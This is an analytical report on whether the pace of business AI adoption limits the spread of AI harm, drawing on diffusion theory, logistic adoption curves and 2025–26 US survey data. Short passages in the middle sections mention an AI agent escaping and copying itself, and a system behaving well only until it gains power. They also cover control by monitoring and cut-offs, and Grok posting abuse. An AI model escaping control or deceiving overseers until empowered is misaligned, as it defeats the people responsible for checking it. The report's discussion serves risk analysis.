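# Does the pace of AI adoption limit how fast AI-driven harm can spread?

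## What lies between an AI capability and its effects on the world?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain abilities faster than businesses, governments and individuals put them to use. A developer may release a program that can draft legal documents or write software, and years later many of the firms that could benefit from it still work much as they did before. American factories were similarly slow to adopt electric power, taking about forty years to switch over fully, according to *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004). Some researchers conclude that slow uptake also limits the speed of AI's effects on society, including harmful ones. Others reply that the most dangerous uses of AI need only a handful of users, or none outside the company that built the system. Forecasts of large-scale harm from AI therefore depend on whether uptake sets the pace. If it does, society would have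 years to respond to a sudden gain in ability, but otherwise it may have very little time.

The best-known version of the argument for a slow pace comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In a 2025 guide to their position, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they describe a "long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society. They split the chain into four stages, adapting the scheme from older research on how innovations spread. The scheme provides useful vocabulary even for readers who reject the conclusions they draw from it.

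### A contract-review tool in four stages

Suppose researchers train a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text, and find that it can read a forty-page supply contract and pick out the clauses a careful lawyer would object to. At this stage, called invention, nobody has used the model to review a real contract. But it has a *capability*, which is something an AI system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

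It is easy to read too much into a good test result. In *AI as Normal Technology*, lecture slides with the same title as the newsletter, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, quotes their explanation that the exam emphasizes subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, and gives little weight to practical skills that are hard to test in a standard format. Their example was GPT-4, a model from 2023. Its successors can do far more, but their test scores still measure only performance on the tests.

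At the next stage, innovation, a software company builds a product on the model. It adds a screen that shows each doubtful clause beside the original text, a link to the customer's document store, and controls on who may see confidential papers. The company also has to make the product dependable, because a tool that misses one bad clause in fifty might score very well on a test and still be useless to a firm that would have to pay for the missed clause. *Deployment* means making the system available for use, which the company does when it puts the product on sale. Deployment can also happen inside an organisation, as when a developer gives a new system to its own staff before any customer sees it.

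The next step is *adoption*, the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Hall and Khan (2003) point out in *Adoption of New Technology* that the choice at any moment is between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits of a new tool come gradually, over years of use, but the buyer spends much of the money and effort, especially the effort of learning, at the start and cannot get it back. A buyer who is unsure of the benefits therefore has a reason to wait even when the tool already looks worth slightly more than its price. The head of a legal department who expects a much improved version in six months might sensibly wait for it, and then face the same choice again.

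The last stage is adjustment. The department stops sending routine contracts to outside lawyers. It trains its junior staff differently, since they used to learn the trade on those contracts. Insurers decide whether a policy covers a clause that the software missed. *Diffusion* is the whole social process in which adoption spreads and work, organisations and rules adjust. It can cost much more than the technology itself. Hall cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that put the full cost of adopting networked computer systems at about ten times the cost of the hardware. Factories that switched to electric power had to redesign their layout and reassign tasks, so many switched only when they were building a new plant anyway. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that restrictions on who may practise law could keep consumers from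 legal help that AI can already give.

Writers divide this chain differently. Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the legal journal Jotwell in 2026, uses three steps. In his example, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Keeping adoption as a separate step is useful in this report because a firm can decide to use a tool long before it changes anything else about how it works.

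Later stages can also feed back into earlier ones. Lawyers who use the contract tool will complain about its mistakes, and the company will fix some of them, which makes the tool attractive to firms that had turned it down. Hall describes such feedback as a normal part of diffusion and as one reason diffusion starts slowly, because new technologies are often only a little better than the old ones when they first appear.

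Researchers also need different evidence for each stage. Narayanan lists benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) for inventions, "uplift" studies (comparisons of how well people do a job with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adjustment that follows. A record benchmark score and a record number of users are evidence about different stages, so researchers can't use one in place of the other.

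### Access, use and delay

The number of people who have access to an AI system is a poor measure of how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion". They look instead at how many people use a capability, for how long, and for what. To show why the purpose matters, they cite a survey in which a majority of American doctors reported using AI. That figure included both doctors who had software transcribe their dictated notes and doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

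*Intensity of use* means how often, for how long and for what an adopter uses AI. Two manufacturers might both buy the contract tool. At one, a single lawyer occasionally uses it on confidentiality agreements. The other runs every supplier contract through it and no longer has a person read the short ones. A survey that measures only whether firms use AI would record no difference between them.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, observe that traditional measures count a company as an adopter whether one worker uses a technology or all of them do. They propose measuring total use, then splitting it into how many people or firms use the technology and how intensively they use it. For instance, the number of card payments per person equals the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of payments each holder makes. Similarly, if 40% of firms have the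 tool and on average put a quarter of their contracts through it, it reviews about 10% of all contracts, provided the firms handle similar numbers. Comin and Mestieri also cite a study of cotton mills around 1910, in which how intensively mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the difference in productivity between countries.

The *diffusion lag* is the time between when a capability first exists and when it is widely used. If the model could first pick out bad clauses in 2026, and half of all firms rely on such a tool by 2034, the lag is eight years. Its length depends on what counts as wide use, so published figures need careful reading. Comin and Mestieri report an average "adoption lag" of 44 years across 25 technologies, ranging from 7 years for the internet to 121 for steam and motor ships. They measure from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country,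 and average over rich and poor countries. Their figure excludes the time it takes for use to spread within the country, and it is not a forecast for AI.

### The adoption curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Adoption is slow at first, then speeds up, then levels off as fewer potential users are left to adopt. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches 1957), the classic study, fitted such curves to the spread of a new type of seed corn across American states and farming districts. Griliches (1960) explained that the method is appealing because it reduces a large body of data to the date adoption begins, its speed and its final level. That final level is often below 100%. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1898, and their share levelled off at around 90% some four decades later. Hall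 presumes that other kinds of motor remained better for a few specialised jobs.

One explanation for the S-shaped curve is that some users gain more than others. A company that signs ten thousand contracts a year gains a great deal from the review tool, a corner shop gains almost nothing, and most firms lie somewhere in between. As the price falls, a few large companies buy first, then most firms within a fairly short period, then the stragglers. Another explanation is that people learn about the tool from those who already have it, much as an infection spreads. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again when few people are left to tell. Hall and Khan show that either mechanism is enough to produce the curve, and that together they reinforce it.

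The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of potential users, from 0 to 1, who have adopted by time t, and t0 is the midpoint, when half have adopted. A larger k means faster adoption and a steeper curve. The share grows at the rate k × s × (1 - s), which is k times the share who have adopted times the share who have not, so growth is fastest at the midpoint. Under this formula, everyone eventually adopts. For a technology that will level off at 90%, s can be read as a share of that 90%.

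Some rearrangement gives the time needed to get from one share to another. From the formula, s/(1 - s) = e^(k(t - t0)). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives ln(s/(1 - s)) = k(t - t0). Mathematicians call the expression on the left the logit of s, so logit(x) = ln(x/(1 - x)). The curve reaches a share b at the date t0 + logit(b)/k and a share a at the date t0 + logit(a)/k. Subtract one date from the other, and t0 drops out:

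time from share a to share b = [logit(b) - logit(a)]/k

As a made-up example, suppose that 5% of firms use the contract tool today and that k is 0.5 per year. The logit of 0.05 is -2.94 and the logit of 0.5 is 0, so half of all firms will have the tool after 2.94/0.5, or about 5.9 years. The same calculation works for other shares.

| Share of firms using the tool | Logit of that share | Years from today |
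|---|---|---|
| 10% | -2.20 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 8.7 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 11.8 |

Doubling k would halve every number in the last column. We can also estimate k from past adoption. By Hall's figures, washing machines took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, and video recorders took less than 10. If both followed a logistic curve towards 100%, k was below 0.055 per year for washing machines and above 0.22 for video recorders, at least a fourfold difference.

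The logistic curve describes how many people have adopted a technology fairly well, but it is much worse at describing how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread logistically once the data include intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri found that the curve fitted badly in 2,084 of 3,921 technology-country pairs (53%). About half of these failures occurred because the ceiling kept rising, as it did with cars and payment terminals. Forecasting from only the first few years of data is also hard, because the early part of the curve gives little indication of where it will level off.

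### The question, stated precisely

The formula does not include capability. If a developer announced a far better contract-reading model tomorrow, the numbers in the table would change only if the model also changed k or the ceiling. It might well do so, since Hall considers improvement over older technology the most important influence on the benefit of adopting, and a tool that never missed a clause would presumably sell faster than one that did. To isolate the effect of adoption, though, it helps to ask which harms would arrive sooner if capabilities jumped tomorrow but adoption continued at its present pace.

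"Its present pace" means that the number of users and the extent to which they rely on AI follow their current trends. The software those users have can still change. A company that sells access over the internet can replace the old model with a new one overnight, giving existing users the new capability without their having to decide anything.

In the contract example, suppose the new model reliably overlooks a certain kind of penalty clause. The damage becomes large only when thousands of firms have stopped reading their contracts themselves, and a better model won't make that happen much sooner if firms keep adopting at the old rate. Suppose the same model is also very good at writing penalty clauses that human lawyers overlook. A single swindler with access to it could start using it on the day of release, and a dishonest employee of the developer could start even earlier.

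## Why might slow adoption hold back harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption limits how fast AI can cause harm. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people and institutions having a large say in how. They think both benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, not from developing it. If so, a laboratory could build far better models next year without making the world much more dangerous that year. They hold that this would be true however fast the research went.

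The link between use and harm is clearest for mistakes. Suppose hospitals hand 1,000 decisions a year to an AI system, it gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $10,000. The yearly damage is 1,000 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $200,000. That falls with a more accurate model and rises if hospitals hand over more decisions, which takes meetings, contracts and training. The argument depends on each mistake having a modest cost. If one use could cost billions, the number of uses would hardly matter.

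Slow adoption would also give people time to notice trouble, and the obstacles to adoption might screen out bad systems. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and the owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it a more important job. They think organisations generally trust a system with serious decisions only after it has done well at less serious ones. A system that behaved well only until it had power would get past this screening. They regard that possibility as an engineering problem, which developers should deal with by testing for deception before and after release.

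### What slows adoption down

The essay describes "speed limits" at every stage between an invention and its effects. In their September 2025 AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so an AI could not overcome them even by redesigning itself. This matters because a limit inside the technology could disappear with the next model. Some of the limits they describe are much more clearly external than others.

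Of the limits on adoption, reliability depends most on the technology itself. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, might book a trip perfectly in a demonstration and still make too many booking errors to be left unsupervised. Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), from Narayanan and Kapoor's research group, borrows its idea of reliability from safety-critical engineering. A reliable agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes when conditions change, can tell when it is likely to fail, and rarely fails disastrously. The paper treats all of these as independent of raw capability, so a developer could improve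 an agent's best performance without improving any of them.

Developers also need experience to find out how a system fails, and that experience is slow to collect in the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and within a few hours had learned to beat any human. The cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers had to expand road trials gradually for safety.

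Some forecasters who expect much faster change doubt that the delay came from outside the technology. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive on the same roads in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The two decades that self-driving cars needed might then mostly reflect how badly AI systems learn from small amounts of experience, which better AI could fix.

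Safety testing and regulation may also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 cases in which institutions use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them. Courts predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, for example, and child-welfare agencies predict whether a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems used regression or other simple statistical techniques that are decades old, with a fairly small number of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods were rare, and none of the systems used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that use lags decades behind invention here, and that safety is a major reason. The list is good evidence for the lag but weaker evidence for the reason, since agencies might also have kept the old methods because the new ones were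 hardly any better.

Epic, a company that sells medical-records software, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This is an excellent clue in old records, since doctors prescribe those drugs to patients who they think have the condition, but it is useless in practice because a doctor who has already prescribed them doesn't need the warning. Testing on more old records would not reveal the fault, and a more powerful model trained on the same records could rely on the same clue.

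The Epic case gives hospitals a good reason to adopt such tools slowly, but it is poor evidence that they do, because hospitals were already using the tool when its failure came to light. Regulators can also be late. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor take this to show that societies can regulate a risky use of automation once it appears. But traders had adopted the technology quickly enough for the crash to come before the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI could spread too fast for regulators to step in. They had seen no examples of such rapid adoption in high-stakes work when they wrote the essay, and they recommend watching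 for them.

Outside high-stakes work, people still have to learn what a new tool is good for and change their habits. A study cited in the essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI as Normal Technology guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

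Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly count this as a success for product design. It is also a problem for the idea that learning curves lie outside the technology, because users did not have to learn when a thinking model would help. The developer had built that decision into the software.

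The main evidence that firms reorganise slowly is again the slow electrification of American factories. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly four decades after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners had some reason to be slow, because electricity saved them little at first. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan explains that owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left the rest of the factory alone. The gains came only when they rearranged the building to take advantage of power that could be delivered wherever a machine needed it. He thinks the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for employees repeats the owners' first mistake, and he expects reorganising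 firms around AI to take decades too.

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan gave the political scientist Yascha Mounk a more recent example, from software. AI already writes most code, but he estimates that writing and fixing code is only about a third of a software engineer's work. Another third is deciding what to build. The rest is delivering it, which includes checking the code, fitting it into the customer's systems and answering for it when it breaks. If AI cut coding time to zero and changed nothing else, each project would take two thirds as long. An engineer could then finish 1.5 times as many projects, and further improvements in coding could not raise that number. In practice, Narayanan says, deciding and delivering have expanded to fill the time saved.

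Mounk asked why AI would not take over those parts too, perhaps in new companies built around it from the start. This seems to me the best reason to doubt the comparison with factories. Many owners put off electrification until they needed a new building, but a new company that does all its work on computers has no old building to replace. Forty years might be a reasonable estimate for a hospital or an insurer but too long for a start-up.

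Law is the clearest case of an external limit on adoption. A firm can rearrange its own work, but it cannot change the rules on liability or professional licences by itself, and a better language model would not make a legislature meet sooner to change them. The AI as Normal Technology guide gives air traffic control as an example of how long institutions can go without changing, since it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the costs are enormous and well known.

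People can choose to lift such limits, though. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, thinks the whole argument depends mostly on one prediction and one choice. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that there is no fast route to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep humans supervising AI and not to skimp on other safety measures. Newman notes that the appeal of capable AI would influence that choice. If he is right, better models can weaken even a legal limit by giving companies and voters more reason to want it lifted.

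### Slow benefits and slow harm

All these limits apply to people who want AI to do useful work dependably. Concluding that they also hold back harm takes a further step, and Narayanan and Kapoor keep the two questions separate. In the AI as Normal Technology guide, they write that their economic and safety arguments share little beyond a few basic premises, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is mainly that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend.

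Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" to mean limiting what a system can do and watching what it does. They borrow many of their methods from older fields of engineering. An operator can give a system access only to the files and tools its task requires, monitor it while it runs, and install a cut-off that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this kind of control does not look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs. Many AI safety researchers would disagree, but that dispute has little to do with how many firms have adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise the possibility that an agent run by a relatively inconspicuous organisation escapes and copies itself. They respond that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, and that better cybersecurity and stronger protection of critical infrastructure would defend against it. Their response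 does not rely on other organisations being slow to adopt such agents.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The danger depends instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares. The paper responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI was changing the job market slowly, noting that economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. But he expected AI to become dangerous quickly in many areas, such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

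This concession seriously weakens the simple inference from slow adoption to slow harm, which works only if the harm has to pass through the same stages as the benefits. Some harms do, since employers can't replace a million workers with software they haven't installed, and a faulty diagnostic tool can't injure patients in hospitals that haven't bought it. But a swindler who uses AI to write misleading contracts doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also excludes military AI, so it gives no reason to expect slow harm there.

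Narayanan has since made the economic argument conditional too. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, although they acknowledged in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology guide that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In the 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defends the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurs. His example of such a break is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He still doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

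### The fastest adopters

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project dispute the claim that adoption is slow. They think Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most conservative users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. To adopt a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the tool to its records, and send its doctors for training, whereas a doctor who wants to consult a chatbot can just open it. Alexander, who practises in the San Francisco Bay Area, reports that he and a growing number of fellow doctors regularly ask an AI whether a treatment plan has any problems.

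He and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. They describe lawyers' use of chatbots as a badly kept secret that becomes public when someone cites a court case the AI made up. Much of this use bypasses institutions and often violates company policy. If so, the list of 50 prediction systems is a poor measure of adoption, because it covers the formal systems that institutions choose but not the tools their staff use on their own.

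Developers are not always cautious either. In 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted graphic abuse for hours. The company took Grok down briefly, then restored it, and according to Alexander and his colleagues, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Competition could spread the habits of the boldest users to everyone else. Newman suggests in Second Thoughts that more careful rivals might be out-competed by start-ups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. The AI Futures Project argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, whose pace of adoption may have little to do with the average firm's.

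The AI as Normal Technology guide came out after this reply and answers it only in part. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly respond that deployment is not diffusion, and that people in risky fields mostly use AI for tasks that aren't risky. In a survey of American doctors they cite, about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is so far below 76% that the two surveys can't have been measuring the same thing, and "clinical decisions" might cover anything from looking up a drug to choosing a treatment. More recently, Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (2026) mentioned a survey by the publisher Elsevier in which doctors' use of AI for any particular clinical activity was still quite low.

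Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is sensible for doctors to ask even an unreliable AI for a second opinion, because it can help them catch errors. The doctor still makes the decision and may lose a malpractice case if it is a bad one. Professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from giving AI a larger role.

I find this convincing as an account of typical use. If a doctor checks one diagnosis a month with a chatbot, patients don't yet depend on it much. I find it less convincing about the safeguards. A hospital can't supervise a use it doesn't know about, and the lawyers cited made-up cases in their filings despite a professional duty to check them and good reason to fear being caught.

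The time people spend using AI is also a poor guide to what is at stake. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs on different countries. The calculation made little sense, but four of the most popular AI models recommended it when asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI and refused to say who had done the calculation. If the reports are true, the AI Futures Project points out, one staff member could have done it in a single session with a chatbot. That session would have made almost no difference to a survey of working hours.

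## How fast are businesses adopting AI?

About a quarter of American businesses with employees used AI in the autumn of 2026, up from about one in six a year earlier. Other surveys put the share above half, and one well-known survey puts it near nine in ten. If only a quarter of businesses use AI, most adoption is still to come, and harms that need wide business use may be years away. Slow adoption can't be delaying those harms much if nine in ten already use it, unless they use it very little.

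The lower figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). It contacts one panel of about 200,000 at a time, so each business gets the questions once every twelve weeks. The sample leaves out farms, government bodies and businesses with no employees.

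Answering the survey is voluntary. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, reports that each round in late 2025 drew only about 20,000 responses. The Bureau compensates by giving more weight to businesses from states, industries and size groups that respond less often, but it cannot correct for enthusiasm about AI. If firms that like AI are also more willing to fill in an online questionnaire, the published figure is somewhat too high.

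### Two changes of wording in a year

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions". In test interviews, some people had answered no to the old question even though they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* includes the Bureau's account of those interviews. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, had complained about the old question for nearly a year.

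The new wording nearly doubled the measured rate, to about 18%. Among the big industries Allen examined, manufacturing had the largest proportional increase, at 159%, or 7.5 percentage points. That makes sense because a factory that used AI to write advertisements but not to make anything could truthfully have answered no under the old wording.

The Bureau's switch to the better question broke its data series. A Census economist told Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, that starting again would make it impossible to follow adoption from 2023 onwards. A government shutdown had also stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, so there are no overlapping answers to link the old and new figures. Any chart that joins them into one line through November 2025 shows a false surge in adoption.

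The rise since then has been real. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the health-care consultancy Kent Applied, compiles every round of the Bureau's survey. The share of businesses using AI was 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 and 17.5% in early February. It then rose to 19.5% at the start of May and 24.6% at the start of October. The Bureau was due to switch to a new yearly sample at the end of July, but the figure rose only from 21.5% to 21.8% then, so new respondents don't explain the growth.

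The logistic formula gives a rough growth rate, k, from these figures. The logit of 0.173 is -1.56 and the logit of 0.246 is -1.12. The two surveys were 0.88 years apart, so k was about 0.44/0.88, or 0.5 per year. At that rate, half of businesses would use AI by about the end of 2028 and 80% by the autumn of 2031.

These dates are very uncertain because the rate k has varied, from only about 0.3 between November and May to about 0.7 between May and October. The slower rate would put the halfway point in 2030, and the faster rate would put it in the first half of 2028. A ceiling below 100% would push the dates back.

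The Bureau has since changed its wording again, for political reasons. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). Since October 19, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Simon Willison compares the old and new questions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The Bureau also replaced its examples, which had included machine learning and voice recognition, with a list that includes marketing, customer service and pricing.

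The new wording seems to have confused some people. In the first round that used it, the share of respondents who did not know whether their business used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports. The share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share answering no fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. The timing makes the new name a likely cause, though nobody has shown that it was.

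Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small fall in the headline figure is poor evidence that firms were giving up AI. The newer examples could also have raised the figure by reminding some respondents of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. In the next round, 25.0% of businesses reported using AI in the two weeks to November 1. That is close to the earlier trend, but comparisons across October 2026 need some caution.

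### Large firms and small ones

Averages across all businesses mostly reflect very small ones, because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Fewer than 1% of firms employ more than half of the workers. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with AI use rates that Willison calculated from the Bureau's files, averaged over the six rounds up to October 4, 2026.

| Employees | Share of all firms | Share of all workers | Firms using AI |
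|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21% to 24% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by the share of firms gives about 23%. Weighting it by the share of workers gives about 34%, a rough estimate of the share of workers whose firm uses AI. The second figure is more useful for assessing many harms, since an insurer with 20,000 staff can affect far more employees and customers than a hundred corner shops.

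Even 34% is probably too low, because the largest employers in the top group use AI more than the rest of the group. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on extra questions that the Bureau added to the survey in the winter of 2025–26. It reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was already 50% to 60%.

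Large firms also adopted AI first. About 30% of firms with 250 or more employees used it in early 2026, rising to 41% by October. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and May. Use among these smaller firms seems to have risen a little since then. Fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI in the spring, but an average of 23.3% did over the six survey rounds to October.

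### Why other surveys give much higher figures

Suppose one company with 910 employees uses AI, and nine companies with ten employees each don't. Only 10% of the companies use AI, but 91% of the workers are employed by a company that does. If 300 people at the big company use AI themselves, 30% of all workers are users. All three figures are correct, and a headline could call any of them "the AI adoption rate".

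Surveys of workers find more AI use than surveys of businesses. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) puts the share at 55% in March 2026, counting anyone who had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, including searching for technical help. In the same month, only about 19% of businesses told the Bureau that they used AI. A worker who looks up an error message with a chatbot would count as a user in the Bureau's worker survey, but their employer might not think of it as the business using AI.

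Executives report even higher rates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about a thousand executives in November 2025, and its results imply that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Allen thinks most of the gap between surveys probably comes from differences in who answers and in whether researchers count firms or workers. For example, firms with 250 or more employees supplied 27% of the Atlanta Fed's responses but only 2% of the Census Bureau's.

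Firm size can't explain most of the gap with the executives' figure, though. Weighting the Census Bureau's rate by employment raises it to 32%, according to results the bureau published a few weeks after Allen's note. That closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. Some of the remaining gap comes from the Atlanta Fed's broad definition of AI, which covers seven kinds of technology, including robotics and self-driving vehicles. Its figure drops to 54% for large language models alone.

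That still leaves 22 points to explain. Allen suggests that some Census respondents may think the question is about substantial use, since the Bureau originally designed it that way. He also notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to present their firms as AI users. Workers' use of chatbots without permission probably explains less of the gap, because it would lead executives to report lower rates than workers do, and executives report higher ones.

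The same executive survey provides the best comparison between countries. Research teams surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives an overall adoption rate of 69%, with the United States highest at 78% and Australia lowest at 59%. Britain was at 71% and Germany at 65%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article in the Japanese technology press. The 78% is the Atlanta Fed's own figure, so this survey doesn't independently confirm it. But because all the executives answered the same questions, the ranking of countries is more reliable than the rates themselves. On this evidence, the other three countries are behind the United States, but not far behind.

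The executives also expected the overall rate to reach only 75% within three years. By their definition, adoption is nearly complete, whereas the Census data suggest it is barely more than a quarter complete. People can therefore cite a respectable survey to argue either that adoption is slow or that it is fast.

The highest adoption rates come from surveys of groups that don't represent businesses in general. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in mid-2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. But 36% of respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Owners who seek out such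 a programme are probably keener than most to try new tools, yet only 15% of those surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

Payment records avoid the problem of vague questions. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports Ramp's count that 56.8% of its customers paid for an AI product in October 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's September figure as more than half of all businesses, but the figure covers only Ramp customers. Сизов's Ukrainian news article *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026) points out that those customers are disproportionately in the technology industry and that many large companies use other providers. The records also include subscriptions that nobody uses and miss free tools. They are probably better for tracking changes over time than for estimating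 how many businesses use AI.

### Did adoption stall in 2025?

In late 2025, several of these sources seemed to show firms losing interest in AI. In September, the investment company Apollo published a chart showing that AI use at firms with 250 or more employees had dropped from about 14% to 12% over the summer, as measured by the old Census question. *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an Economist article that Mint reprinted in January 2026, makes the fullest case that interest was falling. It estimated that the employment-weighted rate of AI use had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%.

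The article also cited evidence from outside the Census. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and his colleagues found that the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. In the Real-Time Population Survey, daily use at work rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI had levelled off after reaching about 40% early in the year. Possible explanations included economic uncertainty, disappointing returns, and middle managers who were less keen on AI than their bosses.

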